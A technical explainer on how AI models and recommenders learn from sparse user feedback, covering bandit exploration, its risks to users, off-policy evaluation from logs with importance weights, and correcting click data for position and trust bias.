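The bound is asymptotic (it describes what happens as $T$ grows without limit), so for any particular $T$ it gives only an order of magnitude. This imprecision matters once verdicts become rare. Suppose 1% of users respond, and the rate is the same for both styles and for satisfied and dissatisfied users. A million answers then yield 10,000 verdicts, and the same formula gives about 90 lost approvals among the rated answers. Since only one answer in a hundred is rated, about 9,000 users in total miss a satisfactory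 answer they would otherwise have had.

Two checks show how rough this figure is. First, a developer could explore on the first 100,000 answers, collect 500 verdicts on each style, and then commit to the winner. B would come out ahead by chance about one time in eighteen, and committing to it would lose 45,000 satisfactory answers over the remaining 900,000. Including the 2,500 lost while exploring, the average loss is about 5,000, below the supposed minimum. Second, at the rate of hearts on Meta's chatbot, about one per thousand replies, the formula gives 67,000, more than the 50,000 the assistant would lose by always using style B. With so few verdicts, a million answers are not enough for the bound to be informative.

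The figures are rough, but the comparison between the two cases still holds. The system learns only from users who give a verdict, while a poor choice affects every user who receives it, including those who give none. If the response rate falls a hundredfold, exploration must therefore expose far more users to poor choices to learn the same amount.

### Evidence from news and advertising

Li and colleagues compared these rules using logs from the news module on Yahoo's front page. In May 2009, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors. The researchers replayed the log and counted an event only when the algorithm would have picked the article the visitor had actually seen. They also simulated how Yahoo might deploy such a system. The algorithm explores on a "learning bucket" of readers and shows everyone else, in the "deployment bucket", the article with the best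 current estimate.

The table gives the click rate as a multiple of the rate for random picks. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Rule | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, same for all readers | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| UCB, same for all readers | 1.59 | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| Fixed share, adapted to the reader | 1.77 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
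| LinUCB | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB with shared weights | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

With plenty of data, most of LinUCB's advantage came from using information about readers. A rule that used the same information but explored a fixed share of the time did nearly as well in the deployment bucket. Careful exploration helped readers in the learning bucket much more. When the rules treated all readers alike, readers in the learning bucket clicked 17% less often than those in the deployment bucket under fixed-share exploration, but only 2% less often under UCB.

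Careful exploration also helped when data was scarce, as it usually is for an assistant that learns from hearts. In that setting, LinUCB with shared weights produced 20% more clicks than the simplest rule. But too much exploration could hurt as well as too little. When the researchers raised α and ε on a separate day's data, clicks in the learning bucket often rose and then fell.

Deliberate exploration looks less useful in advertising. Chapelle and Li used real web pages and advertisements but simulated the clicks, so they knew every advertisement's true click rate and could compute the regret exactly. The algorithms chose among 1,364 eligible advertisements on average and updated once an hour. Choosing at random lost 32% of the attainable clicks. Thompson sampling lost 3.8%, and LinUCB lost 4.1% at its best setting. Exploring a fixed share of the time lost 5.0% at its best setting, the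 same as never exploring on purpose.

One explanation they offer is that users and pages vary so much that the best guess keeps changing, so many advertisements get tried without deliberate exploration. Prompts to an assistant vary at least as much, so an assistant may also learn something without exploring deliberately. The simulated clicks also came from the same kind of model that the algorithms fitted, which makes the uncertainty estimates better than they would be with real people.

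Chapelle and Li's results on delay may matter more for assistants, because developers update language models in batches. In a simulation with ten changing items and a million steps, Thompson sampling had a regret of about 9,100 when feedback arrived immediately and 59,300 when it arrived every thousand steps. UCB's regret rose from 24,100 to 226,200. Delay increased UCB's regret more because UCB repeats the same choice until the next batch of feedback arrives. Delays of up to an hour also hurt UCB more in replays of Yahoo's news log.

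They also tried narrowing the curves that Thompson sampling draws from, which reduces exploration. Average regret often fell, but regret in some runs became very large. That risk matters to a company, which deploys its assistant once and can't average over a thousand runs as a researcher can.

### Short-term loss and long-term gain

The Yahoo and advertising tests measured clicks within days, while two Google teams looked for benefits that take longer to appear. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran live tests on a recommendation platform with billions of users. A learning system picked hundreds of candidates from 10 million items, and a second system ranked them. The existing system already drew some of its candidates at random.

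One change added more randomness by rewarding the system for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the items. The other encouraged discovery by quadrupling the reward for a recommendation when the user enjoyed the item and had not engaged with its topic for a week.

Before the live tests, both changes lowered the usual measure of quality, which is accuracy in predicting what users would consume. The existing system scored 0.070, the discovery reward 0.063, and the stronger of the two entropy settings tested live 0.053. The discovery reward and that entropy setting made recommendations about equally diverse. In the live tests, entropy brought no significant gain in the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and the stronger setting did slightly worse. The discovery reward brought a significant gain over six weeks, and users engaged with increasingly more topics than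 the control group did. In a two-week test of a refinement that also marked surprising items in the user's history, more people returned and more casual users became regular ones.

This is good evidence that users can be happier even when predictive accuracy drops. It is weaker evidence that exploration helps by gathering information, because the discovery reward changed the system's objective. Users may have simply enjoyed the new topics, regardless of what the system learned from showing them. The gain vanished when the team defined a surprise by who had made the item instead of by its topic.

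Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), also mostly at Google, note that ordinary A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions, often find that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. They argue that such tests miss the long-term benefit of giving new and obscure items enough viewers to show whether anyone likes them. They designed experiments to measure how exploration changes the catalogue, and used live experiments to connect the catalogue's growth with users' long-term experience.

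An ordinary test doesn't show this kind of benefit because both groups choose from the same catalogue. If exploration in one group turns up a good item, the other group gets it too, without doing any exploring. The same would happen with an assistant if the developer compared an exploring version with a non-exploring one but trained both on the pooled logs. The Google argument is that exploration enlarges the catalogue and that a larger catalogue increases satisfaction, and the second step is harder to measure. The size of the benefit also depends on how many good items nobody has found yet.

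### Assistants explore mostly by chance

An assistant chooses among whole texts rather than items in a catalogue, and most of its exploration comes from sampling tokens at random. Thompson sampling adjusts to uncertainty about what users like, but token sampling depends only on the probability the model assigns to each text. The model in the email example would write the long reply a tenth of the time whether users had judged long emails ten times or ten million times. A style with a probability of one in a million will appear in about one in a million answers, however good it is.

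Raising the randomness does not fix this. Most of the extra variety is in wording and mistakes, and the Google test of entropy suggests that variety alone may not help users. The bandit rules carry over best when the developer defines a short list of options, such as three lengths of answer or two ways of laying out code, and lets the model write the text within the chosen option. LinUCB can then use the kind of request as context. This setup finds the best option on the list, but people have to write the list, and every fault in the signal affects the choice. If the list included the cheerful sign-off that doubled the click rate without helping anyone, Thompson sampling would quickly settle on it.

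Researchers have tried to go further and steer the exploration of free text. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), a system chose which pairs of answers to send to raters while it fitted a reward model to their choices. The best method drew both answers by a form of Thompson sampling, using a network that estimated its own uncertainty. The language model itself stayed fixed.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update the language model as well. Their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes sixteen answers to each prompt. The full method keeps several versions of the reward model's final layers and uses their disagreement, which indicates where the reward is uncertain, to guide which two answers to compare. The system updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method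 matched standard offline training on 200,000.

Exploration accounts for only part of that tenfold gain, which came from several changes together, including the frequent updates and a small constant added to every reward signal to keep training from collapsing. The paper's figure of a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters and also judged the final results. It compared two answers and gave a preference every time, whereas a live assistant usually shows one answer and gets feedback about one time in a hundred or a thousand.

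One part of the design suits live use. The model writes sixteen answers and the system then picks among them, so exploration never goes beyond what the model would plausibly have written anyway.

Methods that add a bonus for uncertainty to the training itself can go beyond it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that relying on random sampling is inefficient when good answers are unlikely to come up by chance. Sparse early feedback can also make a model drop a promising kind of answer before anyone has tested it properly. Their remedy closely resembles LinUCB. They turn each answer into a vector by averaging the model's internal activations, take the difference $\psi$ between the vectors of two answers, and compute

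$$b = \gamma \sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

where $V$ sums up the comparisons already made and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large when earlier comparisons say little about a contrast of this kind. They report consistent improvements over other methods of exploration. The theory assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of these features, which is a bold assumption for text. For yes-or-no approval, a developer would also have to replace the comparison of two answers with a verdict on one.

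*LAD* (2026), which proposes a training method that keeps reasoning models' output varied, describes a growing body of research in which too little exploration limits reinforcement learning for language models. It notes that many of the remedies require estimates of uncertainty that take a lot of computation. Variety helps more in reasoning tasks than in chat, because an automatic checker recognises a rare correct proof the first time the model writes it. In chat, a rare good answer may get no click from the user, and a single click could easily be due to chance.

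### Limits on what users may receive

Regret counts a bad answer as at most one lost approval, however much harm it does. This is tolerable in a recommender, where a bad suggestion usually wastes a few seconds, but an assistant may be answering a question about a drug dose. Suppose the exploratory style gives shorter answers, and one in 10,000 of them leaves out a crucial warning. Over 50,000 exploratory answers, about five people miss the warning. Regret rises by at most one approval for each of them, and it doesn't rise at all if they liked the shorter answer.

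Users of an assistant also have less chance to protect themselves from exploration than users of a recommender. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) describes how recommenders have long disguised the exploratory items in their lists, because such items often don't match the user's interests. Someone looking at a list can pick something else, but the user of an assistant gets one answer and can't tell that it was an experiment.

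Random assignment does not spread the risk equally. Two people may have the same chance of receiving an exploratory answer, but a bad one could do more harm to someone asking about chest pain than to someone asking for a birthday poem. Algorithms that explore where they are uncertain also give some users more exploratory answers than others. In the LinUCB example, the bonus for students was five times the bonus for programmers only because there was less data on students. For the same reason, users who write in a less common language or have unusual needs would receive more of the experiments, without having agreed to it.

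The older systems had limits that developers can copy. At Yahoo, editors picked every article in the pool, so the algorithm could do no worse than choose a dull one, and only the learning bucket needed exploration. The closest equivalent for an assistant is to explore only among styles that people have reviewed, check each candidate answer before the random choice, and exclude medical, legal and crisis questions from exploration. If a check removes a candidate, the developer has to log the new probabilities. In the email example, removing the long reply raises the warm one's probability from 0.3 to 0.3/0.9, or one in three.

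Each limit reduces what the developer can learn. A developer who never explores on medical questions has to pay experts to judge answers instead. Asking users to opt in deals with consent, but the volunteers may differ from other users. A small share of traffic can also be too small to learn from. Exploring on 1% of a million answers, with verdicts on 1% of those, yields 100 verdicts. Splitting them between two styles gives a standard error of about ten percentage points on the difference in approval, which is twice the gap between A and B. Deliberate exploration therefore suits common requests where mistakes do little harm and users give verdicts quickly, such as completing a line of code, much better than rare and serious ones.

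## Estimating a new policy from old logs

Live exploration is slow and gives some users worse answers, so a developer with a new model would like to test it on feedback that users have already left. Off-policy evaluation uses this feedback to estimate how many past users would have approved if the new model had answered them. Whether a log is sufficient for this estimate depends on what the developer recorded and how the old system chose its answers.

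### What the log has to contain

The log entry for the warm email held the prompt, the reply, its probability and the verdict. It should also include the model version, because a log usually spans several releases, each with its own probabilities. Along with the prompt, the developer should store everything else the model saw, such as earlier turns and hidden instructions. If she also keeps the old model and its sampling settings, she can run it again on a logged reply to recover a probability that wasn't stored.

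The old system must also have chosen its answers partly at random. If it always gave its top-scoring answer, the log contains no user feedback on the alternatives. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that learning from such a log can stay suboptimal no matter how much data is collected.

Variation that nobody randomised is a poor substitute for randomisation. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) shows this with data from the search engine Bing on whether a strong top advertisement helps or hurts the one below it. Users clicked the second ad 7.5% of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time otherwise. But when the researchers split the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the order reversed, to 4.8% against 5.1% for weak second ads and 15.6% against 18.1% for strong ones. The likely reason is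 that people who are shopping click more on every ad. Other hidden causes could reverse the result again, and only randomisation rules them all out.

Chat logs have the same problem. If an assistant writes long answers mainly to hard questions, long answers may have a low approval rate only because the questions were hard.

### Estimates from a single log

In this example, an old policy uses style A with probability 0.9 and style B with probability 0.1, and every user leaves a verdict. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 use A and receive 540 approvals, and 100 use B and receive 70. The developer wants to know what the approval rate would be if the assistant always used B.

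The inverse-propensity estimator weights each verdict by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ is to give the logged answer than the old policy was. With $r_i$ as the verdict (1 or 0) and $p_i$ as the logged probability,

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

A policy that always uses B gives every A answer a weight of 0 and every B answer a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is 70 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.70. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as the logged probabilities are correct. Its variance is high because it depends on 100 answers that each count ten times. The standard error is about 0.08, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.86. If the developer instead showed B to 1,000 new users, the standard error would be 0.014, and about 32 new users would be enough to match the log's 0.08.

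Smaller changes to the policy are easier to estimate. For a policy that uses B half the time, the weights are 0.56 for A and 5 for B. The estimate is 0.65, and the standard error falls to 0.04.

Each probability also has to be the one the old policy used in that context. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions were about code, and the old policy used B on 16% of those and 4% of the rest. B then appeared on 80 coding questions, with 60 approvals, and on 20 others, with 10 approvals. Its raw approval rate is still 70%, but the weighted estimate is (60/0.16 + 10/0.04)/1,000 = 0.625. The raw rate is higher because the old policy used B more often on coding questions, where users were more likely to approve it.

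A common way to reduce the variance is to clip the weights, replacing $w_i$ with $\min(w_i, M)$ for some limit $M$. Lowering $M$ reduces variance but increases bias. With $M = 5$, the estimate for B in the original example is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.04, which is precise but far from the true value. Clipping works when only a few weights are extreme, but here it halves all the weights that matter.

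Bottou and colleagues set weights above the limit to zero and calculate how much of the new policy's behaviour this leaves out. If it leaves out everything, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and the developer knows she needs a log with more exploration, because more data from the old policy would not help.

The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of answers:

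$$\hat{V}_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose B had by chance appeared 110 times instead of 100 and earned 77 approvals. The plain estimate would rise to 0.77, although users liked B no better, while the self-normalised estimate would stay at 0.70. The self-normalised estimate has a standard error of 0.046 and a small bias that disappears as the data grows. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) calls self-normalisation a standard tool, partly because it has no setting to tune, although the paper's title ranks corrections that add a term above those that divide by a term.

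The doubly robust estimator adds such a term. It starts from a reward model's predictions and uses the logged verdicts to correct their errors. If $\hat{r}(x,y)$ is the predicted approval for an answer and $\hat{r}(x,\pi)$ is the average prediction over the answers the new policy would give, then

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat{r}(x_i,\pi) + w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat{r}(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

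Suppose the reward model predicts 60% approval for B. The log has 70 approvals where the model predicted 60. The ten extra approvals, each weighted by 10, add 0.10 to the predicted 0.60. The estimate is again 0.70, with a standard error of 0.047. The variance is lower because the large weights now multiply only the reward model's errors.

| Method, for always using B | Estimate | Standard error | Bias | Variance |
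|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 0.60 | Depends on its training data | As large as the model's error | Usually low |
| Inverse propensity | 0.70 | 0.081 | None if the probabilities are right | High when the old policy rarely chose the answer |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.35 | 0.040 | Towards zero | Lower |
| Self-normalised | 0.70 | 0.046 | Small, and disappears with more data | Lower |
| Doubly robust | 0.70 | 0.047 | None if either the model or the probabilities are right | Lower if the model is reasonably good |
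| 1,000 fresh answers | 0.70 | 0.014 | None | Low |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the product of the reward model's error and the error in the logged probabilities. If the system had logged a probability of 0.125 for B when the true one was 0.10, the inverse-propensity estimate would be 0.56, which is 14 points too low, while the doubly robust estimate would be 0.68, which is 2 points too low. They tested the methods on nine public classification datasets, revealing for each example only whether one randomly chosen label was right. The reward model alone had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the inverse-propensity ones. These tests used exact probabilities, so the evidence that the estimator protects against wrong ones comes from the proof.

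### A test at Bing

Bing shows prominent ads above the search results, and an ad must reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear there. In part of the traffic, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves by a random number on each page view. The multiplier averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They logged 22 million result pages over five weeks, then reweighted them to estimate the number of prominent ads, the clicks and the revenue per page at other reserve levels.

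They also ran a second group of equal size with reserves cut by about 18%, and its measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but did not significantly change clicks or revenue. The estimates became much less certain for reserves outside the range the experiment had explored.

The Bing team randomised one number, so the old and new policies overlapped on almost every page. A developer could also randomise an assistant's length setting, but couldn't use the resulting log to evaluate a model that writes differently.

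### Training on the estimate

Training on an estimate is harder than testing one candidate with it, because training searches many policies for the one with the highest estimate and may pick one that scores well by luck. The estimate can also be systematically wrong. If a thumbs down counts as −1 and everything else as 0, a policy that never gives any of the logged answers has an estimated reward of 0, the best possible, whatever it writes instead. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes a related failure of the usual estimator, called propensity overfitting, and recommends training on the self-normalised version instead.

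In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims dealt with luck by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of approval, their method, POEM, looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat{V} - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the weighted verdicts}}{n}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. This is the reverse of the bonus that exploration rules add for uncertainty, since a learner with only an old log can't go and check its guesses.

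The researchers tested POEM on four labelled datasets with simulated feedback. A weak old policy guessed a set of labels for each item, and the feedback gave only the number of wrong labels. On the dataset with the largest gain, the old policy made 3.4 errors per item, training without the penalty cut this to 2.8, and POEM cut it to 2.2. A model trained on the full correct labels made 1.2. On another dataset, POEM made 0.918 errors per item, compared with 0.921 for training without the penalty. As the researchers made the old policy less random, POEM's improvement shrank until it only matched the old policy's best guesses.

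### YouTube's correction

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a recommender that chose among millions of videos on YouTube. In a small simulation of the problem they wanted to avoid, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst items most often. Training without weights leads to a policy that picks each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. The items with rewards of 5 and 6 each get 14% of the choices, and the best item gets less than 5%. With weights, training finds the best item.

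The team could not log true probabilities because several recommenders supplied the site's videos, including some that the team didn't control and some that were deterministic. Instead, they trained part of the network to predict which video the combined system would show, and used the predicted probability as $p_i$. They ignored the effect of each choice on the rest of the session, which added some bias but greatly reduced the variance. They also clipped the weights at $e^3$, or about 20.

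In a live test, the standard correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time did not change significantly. Because YouTube shows many videos at once, a second version stopped pushing up a video once it was likely to appear somewhere on the page. This raised viewing time by 0.85% over the standard correction. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, each improved system became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't be added up. Only the standard correction, which had the weaker live result, is relevant to an assistant that shows one reply.

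Raising the limit on the weights from $e^3$ to $e^5$, about 148, reduced viewing time by 0.52%. The policy probably overfitted to a few logged videos that happened to do well. Recommender researchers still use this approach. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system that trains only on logged sessions, estimates the old policy's probabilities and multiplies the weights over several steps.

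### Why long text breaks the weights

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is also a product over tokens. If a new model gives each of 200 tokens 1% more probability than the old one did, the reply's weight is $1.01^{200}$, or about 7. At 5% more per token, the weight is about 17,000, and at 5% less, it is about 0.00004. Yet a 5% increase only moves a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.525, and most readers would not notice the difference in the model's writing.

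*PipelineRL* (2025), which presents a system for training language models on long outputs, describes a common check called the effective sample size. It measures how many answers from the current policy would be as informative as the weighted log:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example with styles A and B, the effective sample size is 100, the number of B answers. For a log of 1,000 replies in which one has a weight of 17,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, it is 1.1. The plain estimate then depends almost entirely on one user's verdict. Self-normalising keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but it still depends mostly on that verdict. The doubly robust estimator multiplies the reward model's error on that reply by 17,000. Clipping the weight at 10 makes the estimate stable but no longer accurate for the new model.

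### Star ratings and searches at eBay

eBay's researchers faced the problem of text in an early commercial setting. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, worked with product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. The site showed each user the system's single best translation, so the choice involved no chance, and they had to use methods that don't need the old probabilities.

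Shoppers who hovered over a title could see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. This produced about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. The researchers used the ratings to train a model that had not been trained on product titles. Its score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, was 28.38 before this training and 28.19 after it. Training on the same ratings in random order also gave 28.19.

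The ratings failed mainly because they were a poor measure of translation quality. Half the titles had five stars, which left little to distinguish good translations from bad. Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, and a rating might reflect the photo, the product or a bad experience with the purchase. Users gave one title for bean seeds a single star, while bilingual experts gave it 4.66. Across 1,000 titles, the correlation between users' and experts' ratings was −0.05. The experts also agreed poorly with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12), so part of the problem was that a string of keywords is hard to rate on a five-point scale.

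The second signal came from searches. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English to find products, then translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers rewarded the model for using words from her query in its translation of that title. For example, one shopper searched for a bicycle lock with the word "candado" and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", so the reward favours "candado". After training on about 164,000 such clicks, the model reached 34.52 BLEU, and the share of query words that appeared in its translations rose from 46% to 68%.

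Most of the BLEU gain came without using the queries. Plain imitation of the logged translations gave 31.89, and adding a reward for overlap with those translations gave 34.39. The researchers suggest that the model benefited mostly from seeing product titles for the first time. Filtering by stars made little difference there either, since five-star titles gave 34.35 and a random set of the same size gave 34.16. Rewarding query words instead of overlap added only 0.13 BLEU. It also raised the share of query words matched from 63.2% to 68.1%, but that is almost exactly what the reward measures. The researchers also had to mix in ordinary training on the logged titles to keep the model from learning to output only the query words.

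The search signal was still the better of the two because it came from something the shopper was trying to do. A kept code edit is more like that signal than a thumbs up is.

### Off-policy training in 2025 and 2026

Off-policy training of language models now mostly deals with slightly outdated answers rather than month-old logs. To save time, developers let one copy of a model write answers while another copy trains, so the answers come from a slightly older version. They also use each batch of answers for several updates, as *RAPID* (2025) does with small models. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes both practices as widely adopted.

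The usual correction weights each token separately instead of the whole reply. A token whose probability rose by 5% then has a weight of 1.05, however long the reply is. This adds some bias because it ignores how likely the new model would be to write the preceding text, much as YouTube's correction ignored the rest of the session. *LlamaRL* (2025), a system for training large models this way, also caps each token's weight. It reports that caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well and relieved much of the instability in large training runs. For agents that work over several turns, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) proposes one weight per turn.

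Developers also keep each update small. *EPIC* (2026) describes how PPO, a common training method, clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that it can reuse a batch safely, and how GRPO adapts this by scoring each answer against others in its group. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* notes that clipping suppresses learning from the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. That paper instead applies a random acceptance test to each old token. Accepted tokens are treated as if the current model had written them, and rejected ones keep their usual weight.

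The weights may not matter here. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) found that training stayed stable without them as long as something else limited how far the policy moved. Without that limit, training could collapse even on fresh data. This result applies to answers from a recent version of the same model, so it gives little reason to drop the weights for an old log, where they also correct for how often the old policy chose each answer. *BAPO* (2025) reports that, even with current methods, older data made training unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse, and proposes clipping limits that adapt during training.

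Much of this research concerns mathematics, code and other tasks in which a program can check a new answer within seconds, so new data requires only computing time. Getting one new verdict from users usually requires hundreds of live answers, because so few people respond. Some developers, including Cursor's, accept this and prefer to collect new data after each update.

Another approach is to train a reward model on the logged user feedback and use it to score the new language model's answers. This avoids very large importance weights, but any error in the reward model becomes an error in the training signal. At eBay, a reward model overrated translations with serious faults, so a translation model trained with its help improved its predicted user rating by 1.49 points while its BLEU score hardly changed.

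Old logs remain useful for choices from a short list that the developer can write down. If the assistant picks one of two styles at random and logs the probability of its choice, an answer in style B has the same weight, say 10, whether it is 20 tokens long or 2,000. The estimate is valid as long as the new system writes style B the same way the old one did.

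## Correcting for position and presentation

A log of what a system displayed doesn't show whether the user looked at it. This is a problem for search engines because few people read all ten results on a page. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students mostly read from the top down and paid much less attention to results they had to scroll to reach. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first.

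In a second study with 22 students, one group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Reversing the page moved the average click from rank 2.66 to rank 4.03. If rank alone had guided the students, the average would have stayed at 2.66. If they had kept clicking the same results wherever they appeared, it would have been about 8.3 on a page of ten. So the students did respond to relevance, but the order of the page influenced them heavily. This distortion, called position bias, arises because an item's position changes its chance of being seen or chosen.

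### Two models of a click

The position-based model assumes that a user clicks an item if she looks at its slot and finds the item relevant. If $e_k$ is the chance that she looks at slot $k$ and $r_d$ is the chance that she finds item $d$ relevant, then

$$P(\text{click on } d \text{ in slot } k) = e_k \, r_d$$

Suppose users see the item in slot 1 on 80% of page views and the item in slot 2 on 40%. Item X in slot 1 gets clicks on 24% of page views, and item Y in slot 2 gets clicks on 20%. Dividing each click rate by the chance that the item is seen gives 0.24/0.80 = 30% for X and 0.20/0.40 = 50% for Y. X has the higher raw click rate, but users who see both items are more likely to want Y. This is inverse propensity weighting again, with each click on X counting 1.25 times and each click on Y 2.5 times.

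The cascade model instead assumes that users read from the top, click the first result that seems worthwhile, and leave. The chance of a click in slot $k$ then depends on everything above it:

$$P(\text{click in slot } k) = r_k \prod_{j<k} (1 - r_j)$$

Under this model, everyone looks at slot 1, so X's relevance is 24%. The other 76% of users go on to slot 2, so Y's relevance is 0.20/0.76, or 26%, which is still slightly higher than X's.

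In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell et al. (2008) changed the order of results on a major search engine and compared four models of the resulting clicks. The cascade model best explained clicks at the top of the page. Models in which attention declines with rank, or in which some users click the first result whatever it is, fitted poorly.

In the example, an experiment that swapped the two items would help tell the models apart. The position-based model predicts that X would get 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of clicks in slot 2. The cascade model predicts about 18%, because 74% of users would pass over Y and 24% of those would click X.

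If users read from the top, a developer can also learn from clicks without estimating viewing probabilities. When someone clicks the third result and skips the second, she has probably seen both and prefers the third. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way agreed with those of human judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. The rule worked about as well on the reversed pages, but it yields no preference when a user clicks only the top result.

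### Estimating what users see

Randomly swapping items between slots gives the most direct estimate of the viewing probabilities. If an item is clicked 24% of the times it is shown in slot 1 and 12% of the times it is shown in slot 2, the position-based model implies that users see slot 2 half as often as slot 1. This ratio is enough to rank the items, even though the log doesn't record how often users see either slot. Items don't have to appear in every slot, since the ratio between slots 1 and 3 can be calculated from swaps between slots 1 and 2 and between slots 2 and 3. The drawback, as with any exploration, is that some users get a worse order.

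A developer can also use existing variation in position. If two versions of a ranker ran in an A/B test, the same result may have appeared second for some users and fifth for others. This works best if the versions were assigned at random. If the ranker moved a result up based on information about the user, comparing the two groups mixes the effect of position with that of relevance.

The third approach estimates position and relevance together, using similar items in different slots as well as identical ones. One such method, called RegressionEM, begins with a guess at both and uses it to interpret each missing click. The chance that a user would have wanted an item she did not click is

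$$\frac{r(1-e)}{1-re}$$

For Y, with $r = 0.5$ and $e = 0.4$, this is 37.5%. For X, with $r = 0.3$ and $e = 0.8$, it is only 8%, because the user probably saw X and passed it over. The method then uses these probabilities to update its estimates of relevance and position, and repeats.

Joint estimation fails if items never change slots. If X is always in slot 1 and Y always in slot 2, the log is also consistent with users seeing each slot 80% of the time, which would give X a relevance of 30% and Y 25%. Which item ranks higher depends on which explanation the developer assumes. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proved that a common form of joint model needs either items that swap slots or items with similar characteristics in different slots.

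In their simulations, each with a million search sessions for training, a model that matched how the simulated users behaved recovered the true position bias, even if the old ranker had never varied its order. When the researchers withheld 36 of the 136 characteristics that the old ranker had used, the estimates were wrong, and less random rankings made the errors larger. Reweighting the data as if every item had appeared equally often in every slot reduced this effect, but could not help when the old ranker never varied its order.

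### Trust in the top result

A search result's rank can influence clicks even when people also see the result below it. In Joachims and colleagues' study, judges rated the top two results as equally relevant on some pages. When students clicked only one of the two on those pages, they chose the first 20 times and the second 4 times. On pages where the judges preferred the second result, students still chose the first 15 times and the second 9 times. The counts are small and come from 22 students, but the students looked at both results about equally often, so visibility does not easily explain the difference. The researchers call this trust bias, because people expect the search engine to put the best result first.

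Dividing by the chance of being seen does not remove trust bias. Suppose that users who look at slot 1 click every relevant result and also 10% of the irrelevant ones, just because they are at the top. X's click rate is then

$$0.24 = 0.8\,\big(r + 0.1\,(1-r)\big)$$

which gives a relevance of 22%, down from 30%. A correction therefore has to subtract the clicks due to trust as well as divide by the chance of being seen. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) points out that most methods still fold all of a user's behaviour into a single probability for each slot, which makes it hard to correct for position and trust together.

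The students' clicks also depended on the quality of the whole page. On reversed pages, they clicked results that the judges considered less relevant. A click reflects how an item compares with the alternatives and with what the user expected, and a thumbs up most likely does too.

### Position as a separate input

Advertising and video companies often let the model learn the effect of position during training. The simplest way is to add the slot number to the model's inputs. But in deployment the model has to score items before they have a slot, so the developer enters the same default for all of them, such as slot 1.

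The choice of default position can change the ranking. For example, a model might predict click rates of 10% for app P and 11% for app Q in slot 1, but 8% for P and 6% for Q in slot 5. Q ranks first if the default is slot 1, and P ranks first if it is slot 5. *PAL* (2019), which the newsletter Machine Learning Frontiers describes as Huawei's work on its app store, deals with this by putting position in a separate part of the model that the system uses in training but not when scoring items. In a three-week A/B test, click and purchase-type conversion rates were 3% to 35% higher with PAL than with the baseline methods.

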